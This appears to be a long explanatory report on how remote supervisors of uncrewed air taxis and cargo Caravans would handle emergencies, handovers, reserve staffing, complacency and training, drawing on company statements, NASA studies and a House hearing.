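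Boeing and Wisk also want to carry less spare energy than current instrument flight rules require, relying on precise monitoring to keep flights as safe. Those rules generally require airplanes to carry enough fuel for 45 minutes beyond the planned flight and any alternate airport, which is longer than an entire air taxi trip. A smaller reserve makes the aircraft more practical but leaves fewer landing sites within reach after a fault, so the software has to divert early and the supervisor has fewer alternatives.

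A Caravan has only one engine, so if it stops, the aircraft has to glide. Neither Rose nor Goeller has said whether the software or the remote pilot would choose a field to land in, and Xwing did not publish its procedure for an engine failure. A Caravan that cruises higher than an air taxi gives its remote pilot more time to decide, as long as the link works.

### When something blocks the landing site

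A landing site can become unavailable well before the taxi arrives, perhaps because a broken-down aircraft is sitting on the pad. The vertiport manager is supposed to notice and withhold approval. In this case Wisk gives the supervisor the first decision, as it does whenever a landing clearance fails to come. Nothing is wrong with the taxi, so the supervisor usually has a little time to decide.

If somebody walks onto the pad during the last seconds of an air taxi's approach, the aircraft has to react by itself. Boeing and Wisk plan a landing hazard avoidance system, which could use sensors on the aircraft, on the ground or both. Cameras at the vertiport may also check the pad for people and debris. The software makes the immediate maneuver, and Boeing and Wisk's plan is inconsistent about whether the supervisor could stop it. After the taxi breaks off its approach, the supervisor can again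 decide where it goes.

The hardest case is a blocked pad combined with a lost link. The aircraft can divert to one of the best alternatives it has stored, but it may not receive word that another taxi has just taken that pad. Boeing and Wisk keep a shared record of reservations for pads and secure landing zones, but they don't explain how an aircraft without a link would receive changes to it. The supervisor can't control the aircraft at that point, but could still telephone the vertiport manager and have the pad cleared. Getting other people and aircraft out of the way may be the most useful thing the supervisor can do.

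### Handing over the other aircraft

A supervisor with one faulty taxi usually has two normal ones as well. Boeing and Wisk say that if an emergency needs a supervisor's full attention, the operator may use procedures for handing the other taxis to a colleague. They also say there will be procedures for relieving that supervisor of tasks. They do not describe the steps, how long a handover should take, or what happens if the colleague refuses.

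Xwing's communications software was meant to transfer command of an aircraft from one supervisor to another, in the same control center or a different one. Transferring the data connection looks easier than informing the new supervisor, who also has to find out what the aircraft is doing, what its air traffic controller last said, and whether anything unusual has happened.

The best public discussion of that problem comes from NASA, in Wolter and Davikoff's *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*. The paper describes a May 2022 study in which 13 experts talked through 25 imagined situations over eight days. The experts were six air traffic controllers, three commercial pilots, three remote pilots and one dispatcher. The researchers asked them to imagine one person in charge of several large uncrewed aircraft and to work out who should hand what to whom.

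The pilots mostly preferred to keep the faulty aircraft and hand the normal ones to a colleague, who can understand a normal flight quickly. Explaining a fault takes time, which is short in an emergency. They made an exception for busy airspace, because handing over the faulty aircraft may be safer if it is cruising in a quiet area while the normal one is approaching a major airport.

The group wanted supervisors who cover the same region to sit together, so that they would already know its weather and traffic. Software could track each person's workload and suggest who has room for another aircraft. It could also fill in a checklist with the aircraft's position, clearances and faults for the supervisors to verify. The receiving pilot should be able to review a flight before accepting it.

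Handing flights to a colleague in an emergency could cause trouble for Wisk, whose supervisors become legally responsible for a flight when they accept it. The colleague would have to take on two flights in perhaps a minute, after a much hastier review than Wisk plans before takeoff. The NASA group discussed when legal responsibility should pass from one pilot to the other but could not agree.

These results are expert opinions, since nobody in the study handed over an actual or simulated aircraft. They apply best to cargo, because the imagined aircraft included the Cessna 208 and the experts considered long flights handed from one pilot to the next at planned points. An air taxi flight lasts at most half an hour and stays mostly in busy airspace near a large city, so the exception to the pilots' rule could come up much more often there.

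The other NASA study, *Pilot situation awareness and its implications for single pilot operations* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2015), used a simulator to test something closer to the opposite arrangement, in which the troubled aircraft is handed to someone new. In it, 35 commercial pilots sat at a ground station and helped the lone captain of a simulated airliner. Each pilot flew six scenarios over Colorado and nearby states, with problems such as a failed hydraulic pump or a very sick passenger, and every scenario ended in a diversion.

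In some runs, the pilot was already looking after ten flights, including the one that would need help. In others, the pilot first saw the flight when its captain asked for assistance. The researchers interrupted every few minutes to ask about the situation. Pilots who were new to the flight answered just as accurately as the others. They took about 5.0 seconds to answer, compared with 5.4 seconds for pilots who had already spoken with the captain and 6.7 seconds for those who had only watched the flight.

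Brandt and colleagues concluded that with good displays, a ground operator could immediately help a flight they hadn't been following. The station showed the weather, the flight instruments and a ranked list of runways for an emergency landing, so the pilots using it could look up most of what they had missed. The pilots rated the arrangement with a newly assigned operator as slightly safer. Some pilots who had been managing ten flights said they confused one aircraft's problem with another's, or felt uneasy that they hadn't properly handed over their other flights.

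There are large differences between that simulation and an uncrewed aircraft:

- A captain was still on board to fly, describe the problem and correct a mistaken helper. An empty Caravan has no such person, and an air taxi's passengers can't do that job.
- All the emergencies began during the cruise. The researchers warned that even a short delay in catching up might be too long during an aborted takeoff or landing.
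- A computer redistributed the other nine flights to imaginary colleagues, so nobody had to receive them.
- The published results are mostly ratings and answers to questions. They do not show whether flights with a fresh helper landed sooner or more safely.

The finding is therefore encouraging for a Caravan that develops a fault midway through a long flight, when the automation keeps flying the aircraft and the remote pilot has some time to read the displays. It is much less encouraging for an air taxi a minute from landing. There, the original supervisor should probably keep supervising the faulty taxi, as the NASA experts preferred, because a handover would use up the only time anyone had to help.

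### How much capacity to hold in reserve

A supervisor who keeps a faulty taxi avoids handing over an emergency, but may overload the colleague who takes the other flights. Suppose Ana and Ben each supervise three taxis, and one of Ana's loses a motor. She keeps it and passes the other two to Ben, who now has five, above Wisk's limit of three. By the earlier estimate, five would take up 83% of Ben's time, and he would also have to learn about two new flights. If Ana handed over the faulty taxi instead, Ben would have four, including the emergency, which is still over the limit.

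The arrangement works only if someone has the capacity to take on more aircraft. An operator could keep one extra supervisor on standby with no aircraft, or employ the same number of people and give a few of them two taxis instead of three, so that each could take one more. The second method costs the same and leaves nobody idle, but Ana's two taxis might then go to two different people.

| Taxis in the air | Supervisors needed at three each | Supervisors with one in reserve | Taxis per supervisor | Added labor |
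|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 100% |
| 9 | 3 | 4 | 2.3 | 33% |
| 30 | 10 | 11 | 2.7 | 10% |
| 90 | 30 | 31 | 2.9 | 3% |

One extra person is expensive for a new service with a few taxis, but much less so for a large one. A large operator will have more faults, but separate faults should seldom overlap. At the rate assumed earlier of one fault per 1,000 flight hours, an operator with 90 taxis in the air would have a fault about every 11 hours. If each fault took half an hour to resolve, there would be about a 4% chance that a second began before the first had ended.

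Boeing and Wisk plan for a control center to have several supervisors and at least one fleet manager, but they do not specify how many supervisors would be in reserve or how much capacity would be kept free. They also don't say whether a supervisor may briefly supervise more than three taxis, which would be the obvious alternative to paying for a reserve. Wisk included "worst-case scenarios" in its July 2026 simulation with NASA, but its announcement does not mention handing taxis to a colleague. Xwing described transfers without saying who would be free to accept them.

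Goeller, speaking for Reliable Robotics, told Global Aerospace that remote piloting "reduces reserve pilot requirements". He meant the pilots airlines keep on call to cover illness and delays. Fewer are needed when a pilot at a control center can cover a flight anywhere in the network without traveling to it. But these reserves do a different job from a pilot who waits to take over flights already in the air. If the company keeps to one aircraft per remote pilot, a pilot handling an emergency would have no other aircraft to hand over. None of the three companies appears to have published a staffing rule for emergencies.

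The experts in Wolter and Davikoff's study gave little support to dedicated standby pilots, because using them worked against the efficiency that makes shared supervision worthwhile. They preferred software that would look for a colleague with a low workload. It can find one only if the operator has left some capacity unused, so the operator still pays for a reserve even if nobody has the title of standby pilot. The experts also suggested that a supervisor could keep all her aircraft and pass some of the tasks to a colleague. A colleague might answer the radio for Ana's two normal taxis while she deals with the third, which could be enough for a brief problem.

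### When every aircraft needs help at once

Reserve capacity works because faults on different aircraft are usually unrelated. But a thunderstorm over a city affects every taxi there, so the colleague who would normally take two extra taxis is dealing with the same storm. Suppose ten supervisors have 30 taxis in the air, and the storm cuts the number that each can safely handle from three to two. The operator now needs 15 supervisors, and very few businesses would pay the extra five to wait on standby for such a storm.

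Reducing the number of flights is more practical. If the operator stopped all departures, and the 30 taxis were spread evenly through 30-minute flights, ten would land within ten minutes, leaving each supervisor with two of the remaining 20. Short flights make air taxis busy to supervise, but they help here. However, the calculation assumes that the taxis can land where they planned to, and a storm may close several vertiports at once and send every taxi toward the same few pads.

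Boeing and Wisk have the fleet manager organize the response. As with a change to a single flight, the manager revises the plans and the supervisors approve them. This makes sense because someone has to make sure two taxis aren't sent to the same pad at the same time. But in a center with only one fleet manager, that person could have to revise 30 plans at once. Boeing and Wisk's proposal requires vertiports to allow for diversions when they schedule their pads, but it doesn't specify how many diversions a vertiport should be able to take at once.

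Cargo flights have more room for delay because a Caravan can carry enough fuel to wait for hours or turn back, and its operator can delay a package more easily than a passenger. Joby's Caravan flew around thunderstorms on its 2026 trip, but that trip involved only one aircraft.

If the control network failed, all 30 taxis would enter lost link and continue on their last clearances, so supervisors would have no new flight plans to upload. If each supervisor telephoned controllers about each of their three aircraft, the controllers would get 30 reports while trying to keep other traffic away from taxis that can't respond. One call to each air traffic control facility, listing every affected taxi, would be much quicker. Boeing and Wisk describe the call for a single aircraft but not for a fleet.

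Separate networks make such a failure less likely, so Reliable Robotics has good reason to use two satellite companies as well as ground radio. Separate networks don't help if the control center loses power or has to evacuate. Xwing's design could pass an aircraft to a supervisor at another location, which would help if the second center had enough trained people on duty. If each supervisor watched three taxis, taking over 30 flights would require ten supervisors with no other aircraft to watch.

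## How the plans deal with complacency

All of these emergency arrangements assume that the supervisor is paying attention when trouble starts. None of the three companies appears to have published a plan for keeping its supervisors attentive, and their public descriptions of the job do not appear to mention complacency, boredom or fatigue. Wisk comes closest to addressing the problem, mainly by arguing that its aircraft should stay safe no matter how slowly the supervisor reacts.

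### What the companies have said about monitoring

Boeing and Wisk address complacency once in their concept of operations, while explaining why air taxis should fly fixed routes. Fixed routes make flights predictable, so software in the control center and at air traffic control can check whether each taxi is following its plan. Boeing and Wisk call this automated checking essential because "people are poor at simple monitoring functions". If a taxi is early or late enough at a waypoint to disturb other traffic, perhaps because the wind has changed, the software can alert the supervisor that the flight may need a new plan.

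Software that compares a taxi with its plan is a good remedy for complacency in one kind of monitoring. It detects when a taxi strays from its plan, but not when the plan itself is bad. If fog is forming over the destination, for example, the software won't flag a taxi that is heading there on schedule. Other software may warn about the fog, but only if an engineer thought to include that warning.

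Elsewhere, Boeing and Wisk worry that the supervisor will have too much work rather than too little, and they suggest giving a busy supervisor fewer aircraft. They also make the supervisor responsible for verifying, before and throughout each flight, that its path avoids traffic, weather, terrain and obstacles. This is close to the kind of monitoring they say people do poorly.

Jonathan Lovegren told Aviation Week in 2024 that supervisors would likely "not be doing much at all" when things go well. He presented this as a requirement of the design, since a person supervising five or ten aircraft can give each one only limited attention. He expected supervisors to approve takeoffs, keep track of the flights and the weather, and perhaps talk to controllers. David Oord, Wisk's policy manager, told NBAA that automating routine work would free the supervisor for "high-level aeronautical decision-making".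 Neither explained what would keep a supervisor alert between decisions.

Wisk's published research also focuses on overload. Its 2025 article on workload recommends ranking alerts by importance and automating routine tasks. AIN's list of what Wisk measured in its July 2026 simulation with NASA included nothing specific to boredom or to the decline of attention over a shift.

Reliable Robotics may have done relevant work, but it does not appear to have published it. In 2021 the company quoted its director of remote piloting, Casey Klebba, as saying that routine flights from the control center were essential for "developing human factors guidelines for commercial remote piloting". Such guidelines could well cover attention and fatigue. Xwing and Joby have described what their supervisor does without discussing how that person stays alert.

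Researchers have been more direct about complacency. For *The unseen hand*, an article in Flight Safety Australia, Marchbank interviewed Alan Hobbs, who studies human factors at San Jose State University and NASA Ames. Hobbs said that people are not good at monitoring automation when they have little to do, and that a sudden jump from monotony to an emergency can startle them. Lovegren likewise did not want operators to go from a relaxed setting to "suddenly being a fighter pilot".

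### Why a lapse might do little harm

Lovegren's solution is to make the supervisor's attention matter less. He says Wisk designed its aircraft so that safety is not "dependent on the response time of the operator". This is a strong argument because complacency is most dangerous when automation fails and a person is the backup. If the backup is another computer and the aircraft can finish the flight alone, a supervisor can look away for 20 seconds without delaying anything important.

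Uncrewed aircraft have to meet much of this standard anyway, because they must be able to land safely after losing the control link. A supervisor who has fallen asleep seems no worse than a lost link. The approach also has an advantage over telling supervisors to concentrate harder, which is unlikely to cure complacency.

But a sleeping supervisor, unlike a lost link, goes unnoticed. The lost-link procedures alert the controllers when a link fails, but none of those procedures begins when a supervisor stops paying attention, because the link still works. The controllers go on expecting replies, and the aircraft's computers can't distinguish an inattentive supervisor from one who has nothing to send.

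Marchbank describes a crash that shows why a partial failure can be worse than a complete one. In August 2021 an Air Force Global Hawk, a large uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft, had been flying for 14 hours when its ground workstation locked up. The aircraft was programmed to return to base after such a failure, but the remote pilot did not cut the ground link, and the aircraft stayed too high. It attempted a missed approach, missed the runway and flew into the ground near Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. Air Force investigators found that the aircraft would have descended normally if the pilot had cut the link. The automatic fallback needed a person to act before it would work properly, and nothing in Marchbank's account suggests that the pilot was bored or distracted.

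Designers could close this gap by treating an unresponsive supervisor as a kind of link failure. Many American locomotives have a device called an alerter, which sounds a warning if the engineer hasn't touched the controls for a while and applies the brakes if the engineer still doesn't respond. An aircraft can't simply stop, but the supervisor's workstation could call a colleague after one unanswered prompt and notify air traffic controllers after a second. None of the three companies appears to have publicly described such a system.

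Reliable Robotics can't use Lovegren's argument as fully as Wisk can, because its chief executive wants people to make some fast decisions. In AOPA's *Flying without a pilot*, Robert Rose said that automation could keep the wings level and establish the best gliding speed, while people are best at "making quick decisions" about where to land. In an interview with Lee (2023), *Reliable Robotics’ Rose on flight automation*, he said that when an onboard monitor alerts the remote pilot to a problem, the pilot might decide to land immediately, or to divert and circle for a while.

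If a Caravan lost its engine 5,000 feet above the ground and descended at an assumed 1,000 feet per minute, the remote pilot would have at most five minutes. Noticing the alert and working out what had happened might take a minute, while the aircraft flew on, possibly away from the best field. A lapse in attention then would affect safety unless the software had already picked a landing site.

### What a lapse would cost in each duty

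Even on Wisk's aircraft, the supervisor keeps several duties that the automation does not fully cover. Most of these allow minutes rather than seconds to respond. The extra time helps, but a lapse of attention can also last minutes.

Supervisors don't have to accept a flight plan quickly, but their review, the last human check before the passengers take off, can become a formality. At four plans an hour and 1,200 hours on watch a year, a supervisor with three taxis would approve 4,800 plans annually. If one plan in 10,000 contained an error that only a person could catch, that supervisor would see one about every two years. Software can catch many of the other errors. Rose told NBAA, for example, that Reliable Robotics' system refuses any flight plan that would take the aircraft into terrain. But if a vertiport manager has closed a pad and forgotten to update the shared record, the planner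 and the checking software have the same wrong information.

A supervisor usually has some time to respond to weather, but has fewer options the longer they wait. Suppose fog starts to form at the destination ten minutes into a 30-minute flight. A supervisor who notices at once can turn the taxi around or choose among several vertiports. Fifteen minutes later, the taxi may have only enough charge to reach one. Its automatic diversion may come too late to help, because it is triggered by low energy, not by fog. Zipline also relies on people to respond to weather. Jon Hanlon, one of its directors, told NBAA that its drones handle their own faults, and that the monitoring pilot steps in for things beyond the individual aircraft, such as changes in weather.

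Air traffic controllers expect a fast response. If a controller's call goes unanswered for one minute, a taxi cruising at 120 knots flies two nautical miles along its old path, and controllers near large airports commonly keep aircraft three nautical miles apart. The taxi's collision avoidance equipment should still prevent a crash, but the controller may have to turn other aircraft out of the way. The delay therefore mostly affects people outside the company. Wisk could also lose the controllers' cooperation, which its plan for three aircraft per supervisor depends on.

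The harm from a lapse in attention is hardest to estimate when the supervisor misses something that no alarm covers. For example, three taxis might cross the same river within ten minutes and each meet a slightly odd gust. Every reading would be within limits, so no alarm would sound, but a person might connect the gusts and send the next taxi another way. Hobbs pointed out that ground supervisors can't smell smoke or feel the aircraft shake, and may not know that it is flying through hail. Even an attentive supervisor would miss some of these signs, so a lapse removes only the chance of catching them.

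The design of the screens affects an operator's chance of noticing a problem. In *Drone Operations in the Age of Autonomy*, Waterford describes the work of operators at Windracers, another developer of uncrewed cargo aircraft. When an aircraft drops medical supplies by parachute, the operator's job "is to watch" for anything unexpected in the terrain or weather and decide whether to delay or abort. Waterford, who leads the company's mission software team, wants screens that use AI to flag only what is abnormal, so that operators don't have to follow every reading. That would help with crowded screens, but operators who mostly see exceptions are less likely to notice one that the AI failed to flag.

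A supervisor has to know enough about the flight to disagree with the software. An inattentive supervisor may accept a poor diversion or override a good one using information that is ten minutes old. Rose told Lee that Reliable Robotics checks every command from the remote pilot so that nobody can send the aircraft too low, too fast or too slow. The checks don't stop unwise commands, such as diverting to an airport where the weather is worse. A supervisor who hasn't been following the flight also has little of the context that Xwing expects its supervisor to add.

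Lovegren's argument is convincing for failures that develop in seconds, because a computer would respond faster than even an alert person. It is weaker for weather and radio calls, and it hardly applies when a supervisor approves a bad plan, because the problem there isn't a slow response. The remaining risk depends on how often the software encounters a situation it can't handle, and none of the companies appears to have published an estimate of this.

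### A busy taxi desk and a quiet cargo flight

A supervisor with three air taxis and about eight takeoffs and landings an hour has little opportunity to doze, so complacency is the greater danger. Before each landing, the supervisor confirms that the pad is free, and it has been free on the last thousand landings. If a controller calls about one taxi while another waits for approval to land, the easiest way to save time is to approve the landing after only a glance. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under these conditions.

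On long cargo flights, the risk is instead the vigilance decrement. According to FLYING Magazine's *Joby Logs 7,000 Autonomous Miles in Military Exercise*, Joby's Caravan flew more than 7,000 autonomous miles in more than 40 hours during a 2025 military exercise, including a round trip of nearly 5,000 miles over the Pacific. At the average speed those totals imply, about 175 miles per hour, each crossing took about 14 hours if flown without stopping, most of it over open water with little traffic. Mackworth's volunteers began missing signals within half an hour, but Joby does not appear to have said how long each supervisor stayed at the desk.

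Uneventful flights are harder to monitor at night. Rose told NBAA that the Caravans at Reliable Robotics' cargo airline do much of their flying at night or on instruments, with one pilot. A supervisor on the ground avoids some of the strain of that work, such as sleeping away from home, but still has to stay awake in the early morning, when people are least alert. Research on duty hours and fatigue among people who operate uncrewed aircraft is scarce, so regulators have little evidence for deciding how long these shifts should be.

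Some cargo flights are short, though. The planned route from Albuquerque to Santa Fe should take a Caravan less than half an hour, and Durango is about an hour away. Daleo notes that Albuquerque's airport handles civilian and military traffic, so a remote pilot with one aircraft would have a busy departure and then only a short lull.

The air taxi supervisor's job could also become quieter over time. If Wisk cut radio calls, as Lovegren hopes, and also removed most of the approvals, the job would become more like monitoring a long cargo flight, except that the supervisor would have to keep track of ten aircraft instead of one.

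### How rarely a supervisor's judgment would be needed

Suppose a supervisor spends 1,200 hours a year on watch, and an event that needs human judgment occurs once in every 10,000 flight hours. Both figures are assumptions. The event rate is a tenth of the fault rate assumed earlier, because software or a checklist should settle most faults. The calculation is:

events per year = hours on watch × number of aircraft ÷ 10,000

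With three aircraft, this gives 1,200 × 3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.36 events a year, or one about every 2.8 years. With ten aircraft, the rate is 1.2 events a year. The table also shows the chance that a supervisor goes a year without an event, assuming events occur at random, and the time available for each aircraft if the supervisor divides every hour equally among them.

| Aircraft per supervisor | Events per year | Average time between events | Chance of a year with none | Time available per aircraft each hour |
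|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 8.3 years | 89% | 60 minutes |
| 3 | 0.36 | 2.8 years | 70% | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.7 years | 55% | 12 minutes |
| 10 | 1.2 | 10 months | 30% | 6 minutes |

Assigning more aircraft to each supervisor gives supervisors more practice but leaves less attention for each aircraft, because fewer people share the same amount of flying. A company that flies 36,000 hours a year should expect 3.6 of these events, regardless of how many supervisors it has. If each supervisor watches three aircraft, ten supervisors share those events, and most will see none that year. If each watches ten, three supervisors share them, and each gains experience about three times as fast, though one event every ten months is still very little practice. But when an event happens, the supervisor has been giving that aircraft at most six minutes of attention an hour and has nine others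 to look after.

These events are far rarer than anything in the experiments on attention. Mackworth's volunteers had 24 double steps an hour to find, while a supervisor with three aircraft would spend an average of 3,333 hours on watch between events. No laboratory can run a test that long, but studies of visual search suggest that rarity makes people miss things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task like screening luggage. They missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Those percentages don't carry over directly to aircraft, because an alarm would make many faults easier to spot than a tool in a picture.

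Alerts are also less effective when real events are rare. Suppose a real event occurs once per 10,000 flight hours, and the software catches every one but also gives one false alert per 100 flight hours. A supervisor with three aircraft would get a false alert about every 33 hours on watch, and 100 false alerts for each real one. Quickly dismissing an alert would be the right decision 100 times out of 101. Automatic alerts therefore mostly shift the supervisor's complacency from the aircraft to the alerts.

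### Possible safeguards

An operator could give supervisors regular tasks that keep them aware of each flight. The most relevant evidence comes from a four-hour simulation that Mary Cummings and colleagues ran for *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). Participants supervised several uncrewed vehicles that needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and were distracted almost half the time. The second-best performer was distracted for nearly a third of the session but still did well by checking back at intervals. This suggests that regular checks may be a more realistic goal than constant watching.

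Wisk might benefit from asking the supervisor every ten minutes where a given taxi would land if it had to divert immediately, then showing the software's choice. Answering would refresh the knowledge needed in an emergency. Pointless tasks would be worse, because people with too little to do tend to find work for themselves, and unnecessary commands can disrupt automation that was working properly.

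Reliable Robotics already gives its supervisor something like an active task, although it doesn't describe the task as a safeguard against complacency. In the 2023 flight with nobody on board, Danah Tommalieh pressed a "go" button and the Caravan flew itself, but she had to follow the flight so she could announce each leg of the circuit over the radio, as a pilot on board would. Boeing and Wisk would give the supervisor less of this task, since they suggest that some of the necessary radio calls could use recorded or synthesized speech.

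Airport screening machines commonly add pictures of weapons to images of real bags, and the screener soon sees a message saying it was a test. A control center could similarly show a harmless false reading and time the supervisor's response. But a test might distract the supervisor from a real problem, and supervisors might start to assume that any strange reading is a test. In later experiments by Wolfe's group, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets after these became rare again. Supervisors could therefore spend ten minutes handling simulated faults before each shift, which would be safer because it would put no false signals on a live flight.

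None of the three companies has announced either method for supervisors on duty. Reliable Robotics did prepare Tommalieh by injecting failures into simulations and measuring her response. Rose told AOPA there were "hundreds and hundreds of simulations". They are good preparation for a first flight, but they would not show how she responds six hours into an uneventful night shift.

Attention monitoring would use cameras or other sensors to detect a supervisor who is looking away or falling asleep. Wisk tracks participants' eyes and heart rates in its simulator tests but has not announced plans to do so in operations. Reliable Robotics and Joby do not appear to have announced any such monitoring. The technology is already common in cars, with mixed results. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who drove Teslas with partial automation switched on. The drivers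 usually responded to attention warnings, but they also learned when to expect them and did other things in between. Supervisors might do the same. A camera also can't tell whether someone looking at a screen is thinking about it, and staff may reasonably object to being filmed all day.

Limits on time at the desk have the longest history. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their performance. Air traffic controllers in the United States generally work no more than two hours before a break, and European rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing. The best length for a supervisor's watch is uncertain. A 2020 study by Daniela Buser and colleagues found that professional screeners could work for an hour without doing worse, but they had to judge a new bag every few seconds, and a supervisor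 on a cargo flight doesn't have to make decisions that often.

When supervisors rotate, each handover is a chance to lose information. An air taxi operator could avoid most handovers because no flight lasts more than half an hour. A supervisor due for a break would stop accepting new flights and leave once the last one had landed. If the three taxis landed at even intervals, the supervisor would work at about half capacity for those 30 minutes, wasting roughly an eighth of a two-hour watch.

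On a long cargo flight, one supervisor has to hand over to another while the aircraft is in the air, but the operator can choose a quiet moment to do it. Hobbs suggested that handovers follow the airlines' "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical phases of flight. He also questioned whether control rooms should have comfortable chairs and subdued lighting, since both encourage sleepiness. Boeing and Wisk say that operators may establish procedures for handing over aircraft at shift changes, but none of the three companies appears to have published a limit on how long a supervisor may watch without a break.

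## Who may become a supervisor, and how skills are trained and kept

Even a rested, attentive supervisor must know what to do when something fails, and that depends on whom the company hired, how it trained them and how much they remember years later. The three companies have published little about any of this, partly because nobody has yet settled what license the job requires.

### Pilot, controller or something new

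In its 2023 article on the role, Wisk left open whether a multi-vehicle supervisor would be a commercial pilot, an air traffic controller or both. It said it was working with the FAA and NASA on tests to find out which skills and certificates the job needs. Wisk will then suggest requirements, and the FAA will approve the final ones.

Pilots and controllers each have some of the skills a supervisor needs. Pilots know how weather and a shrinking energy reserve limit their choices, and they are used to answering controllers. Controllers are used to following several aircraft on a screen and switching quickly between them, but they don't carry out the instructions they give or manage an aircraft's battery. Neither job includes much practice at judging whether software has picked a sensible landing site.

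Wisk also wants to recruit people whom medical rules keep out of an airline cockpit. Its example is someone in a wheelchair, which makes sense for a workstation without rudder pedals. Other medical rules exist because a pilot might have a seizure or a heart attack in flight, which is less dangerous when the aircraft can land by itself and a colleague sits at the next desk. A supervisor would still need to hear a controller over the radio and answer clearly, so some medical standard will probably remain.

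Aviation Week's *How Pilot Training Is Developing* reports that Wisk is working on crew qualifications under Part 61, the FAA's rules for certifying pilots and flight instructors. Controllers and airline dispatchers come under a different part, so Wisk seems to be heading toward some kind of pilot certificate, perhaps a new one. That would not necessarily exclude the people it hopes to recruit, since glider pilots hold Part 61 certificates and don't need a medical certificate.

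Qualifications for supervisors did not exist in December 2025, when a House subcommittee held a hearing on air taxis and other new aircraft (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *America Builds*, 2026). The chairman, Troy Nehls, asked whether a pilotless system fitted the FAA's 2024 rule for powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and cruise on wings. Tyler Painter, Wisk's chief financial officer, called the rule a good foundation but said the industry would have to use the eIPP, the federal trial program, to extend it to certification and training for jobs like the multi-vehicle supervisor.

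The 2024 rule fits Wisk poorly because it assumes someone at the controls. It lets a commercial pilot qualify to command a powered-lift aircraft after 35 hours in command of one, instead of 50, and up to 15 of those hours can be in an advanced simulator. One of its training options requires flight controls that both the student and the instructor can reach. For a Wisk supervisor, 35 hours of hand-flying would mostly teach skills that the job doesn't use.

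An FAA research report (2026) recommends rules for a generic remotely piloted powered-lift vehicle with two levels of automation, but a researcher's recommendation is an early step toward regulation. In July 2026, Wisk was still evaluating with NASA whether one person could manage three aircraft, so a final list of qualifications may take some time. Wisk's new owner, Archer, may also want something different.

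Rose gave a firmer answer for Reliable Robotics after the 2023 flight. He told Buonocore that, for the foreseeable future, pilots in the control center would need FAA certification and extensive training, much as commercial pilots do. He ruled out treating the job as gig work or letting people do it from home. But Reliable plans to license its system to other operators, and they would do their own hiring.

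FAA certification could be a fairly demanding requirement. Under current charter rules, a pilot needs at least 1,200 hours of flight time to command a cargo Caravan on instruments. Rose does not seem to have said whether Reliable wants the same minimum for remote pilots. If that minimum applied, Reliable would be recruiting from the limited supply of experienced pilots that cargo airlines compete for. But a job near home might attract some pilots who have left flying.

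Joby's choice of title also suggests that its supervisors would need a pilot certificate, because the pilot in command of a large civil aircraft normally does. Neither Joby nor Xwing before it appears to have said how many hours, which ratings or what medical standard its supervisors would need. The supervisor in Xwing's 2022 demonstration was the company's flight test operations manager, which is weak evidence of whom Joby would hire for a daily cargo service.

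### Dispatchers and the question of jobs

The Transport Workers Union of America, whose members include airline mechanics and dispatchers, argued in a letter in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's record that complicated air taxi operations should also have to use certified dispatchers. At an airline, the dispatcher plans the flight, calculates the aircraft's weight and balance, and can keep it on the ground in bad weather. Charter rules let the pilot do this work instead. The union called this unreasonable or impossible for many proposed air taxi services, which may have no pilot on board.

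The argument applies better to Wisk than to Reliable Robotics. Wisk's fleet manager does much of a dispatcher's work, and a careless one could make an error that the supervisor's brief review would miss. Wisk does not appear to have said whether its fleet managers will need a dispatcher's certificate. Reliable's remote pilot programs the flight personally and could do the dispatching too, as a charter pilot may today. The union has an interest in more certified jobs, but it pointed out that the largest charter operators already employ licensed dispatchers, though they don't have to.

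The dispatcher's certificate might help Wisk argue for a wider pool of supervisors. Applicants for the certificate need about 200 hours of instruction and have to pass written and practical tests. They don't need a medical certificate, so a wheelchair user can already hold a licensed job with legal responsibility for airline flights.

The union also doubted that uncrewed aircraft would ever be safe enough to carry passengers low over cities. The published record contains no reply from Wisk or Reliable to the letter.

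Representative Andre Carson, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked Rose how companies were working with labor so that automation would relieve the workforce and improve safety. Rose described the accidents that his company's autopilot and navigation system should prevent, but mentioned no union or joint project. Carson's written statement said the new technology should "supplement, not replace" pilots in the cockpit, which is hard to reconcile with an aircraft that has nobody in the cockpit, but he did not press the point.

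Another member, Nellie Pou of New Jersey, was running out of time when she said she had more questions about labor, training and staffing. Rose later answered five written questions, which covered collision avoidance, military supply, air traffic funding, the FAA's structure and service to small airports, but not what a remote pilot should know. Gregory Pecoraro, who represents state aviation agencies, wrote in reply to a different member that AI would let one person supervise several aircraft, but he did not discuss that person's qualifications.

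Wisk says the supervisor's role will create jobs and that it does not propose to replace pilots on commercial airliners. That is fair for a service that doesn't exist yet, although a fleet with three taxis per supervisor would need about a third as many supervisors as a piloted fleet would need pilots. Reliable's airline already employs pilots, one in each Caravan, and Rose did not tell the subcommittee what would happen to them when the aircraft no longer needed them on board. They would be obvious candidates for the control center.

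### The training so far

Reliable Robotics has described the training of only one person, Danah Tommalieh. Rose told Buonocore that Tommalieh had practiced in "hundreds if not thousands" of simulator sessions before the 2023 flight. After each simulated failure, she had to make the right radio calls and get the aircraft back to the runway. Rose told AOPA that this was much like a flying lesson in which the instructor pulls back the throttle and watches how the student responds.

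Few later supervisors will have Tommalieh's background. She is a commercial pilot and an engineer who helped develop the remote flight system, worked on programming its interface and played a large part in setting up training for the role. Rose said she was the natural choice because she knew the system best. At 15 minutes each, 500 of her sessions would total 125 hours, half the flight time normally required for a commercial pilot's certificate. An airline could give a new hire that many hours, but not the knowledge of someone who had designed the screens. Reliable had two remote pilots at the time and does not appear to have published a syllabus for training more.

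Wisk has planned for a training program but has not published its contents. In an undated job notice, *Airline Operations Training Manager*, Wisk sought someone to create and maintain the program for the airline it intended to run. Painter told the subcommittee that Wisk and the city of Sugar Land, Texas, were looking at sites for possible training facilities at the local airport. Joby does not seem to have described how it trains the people who supervise its Caravan from the ground.

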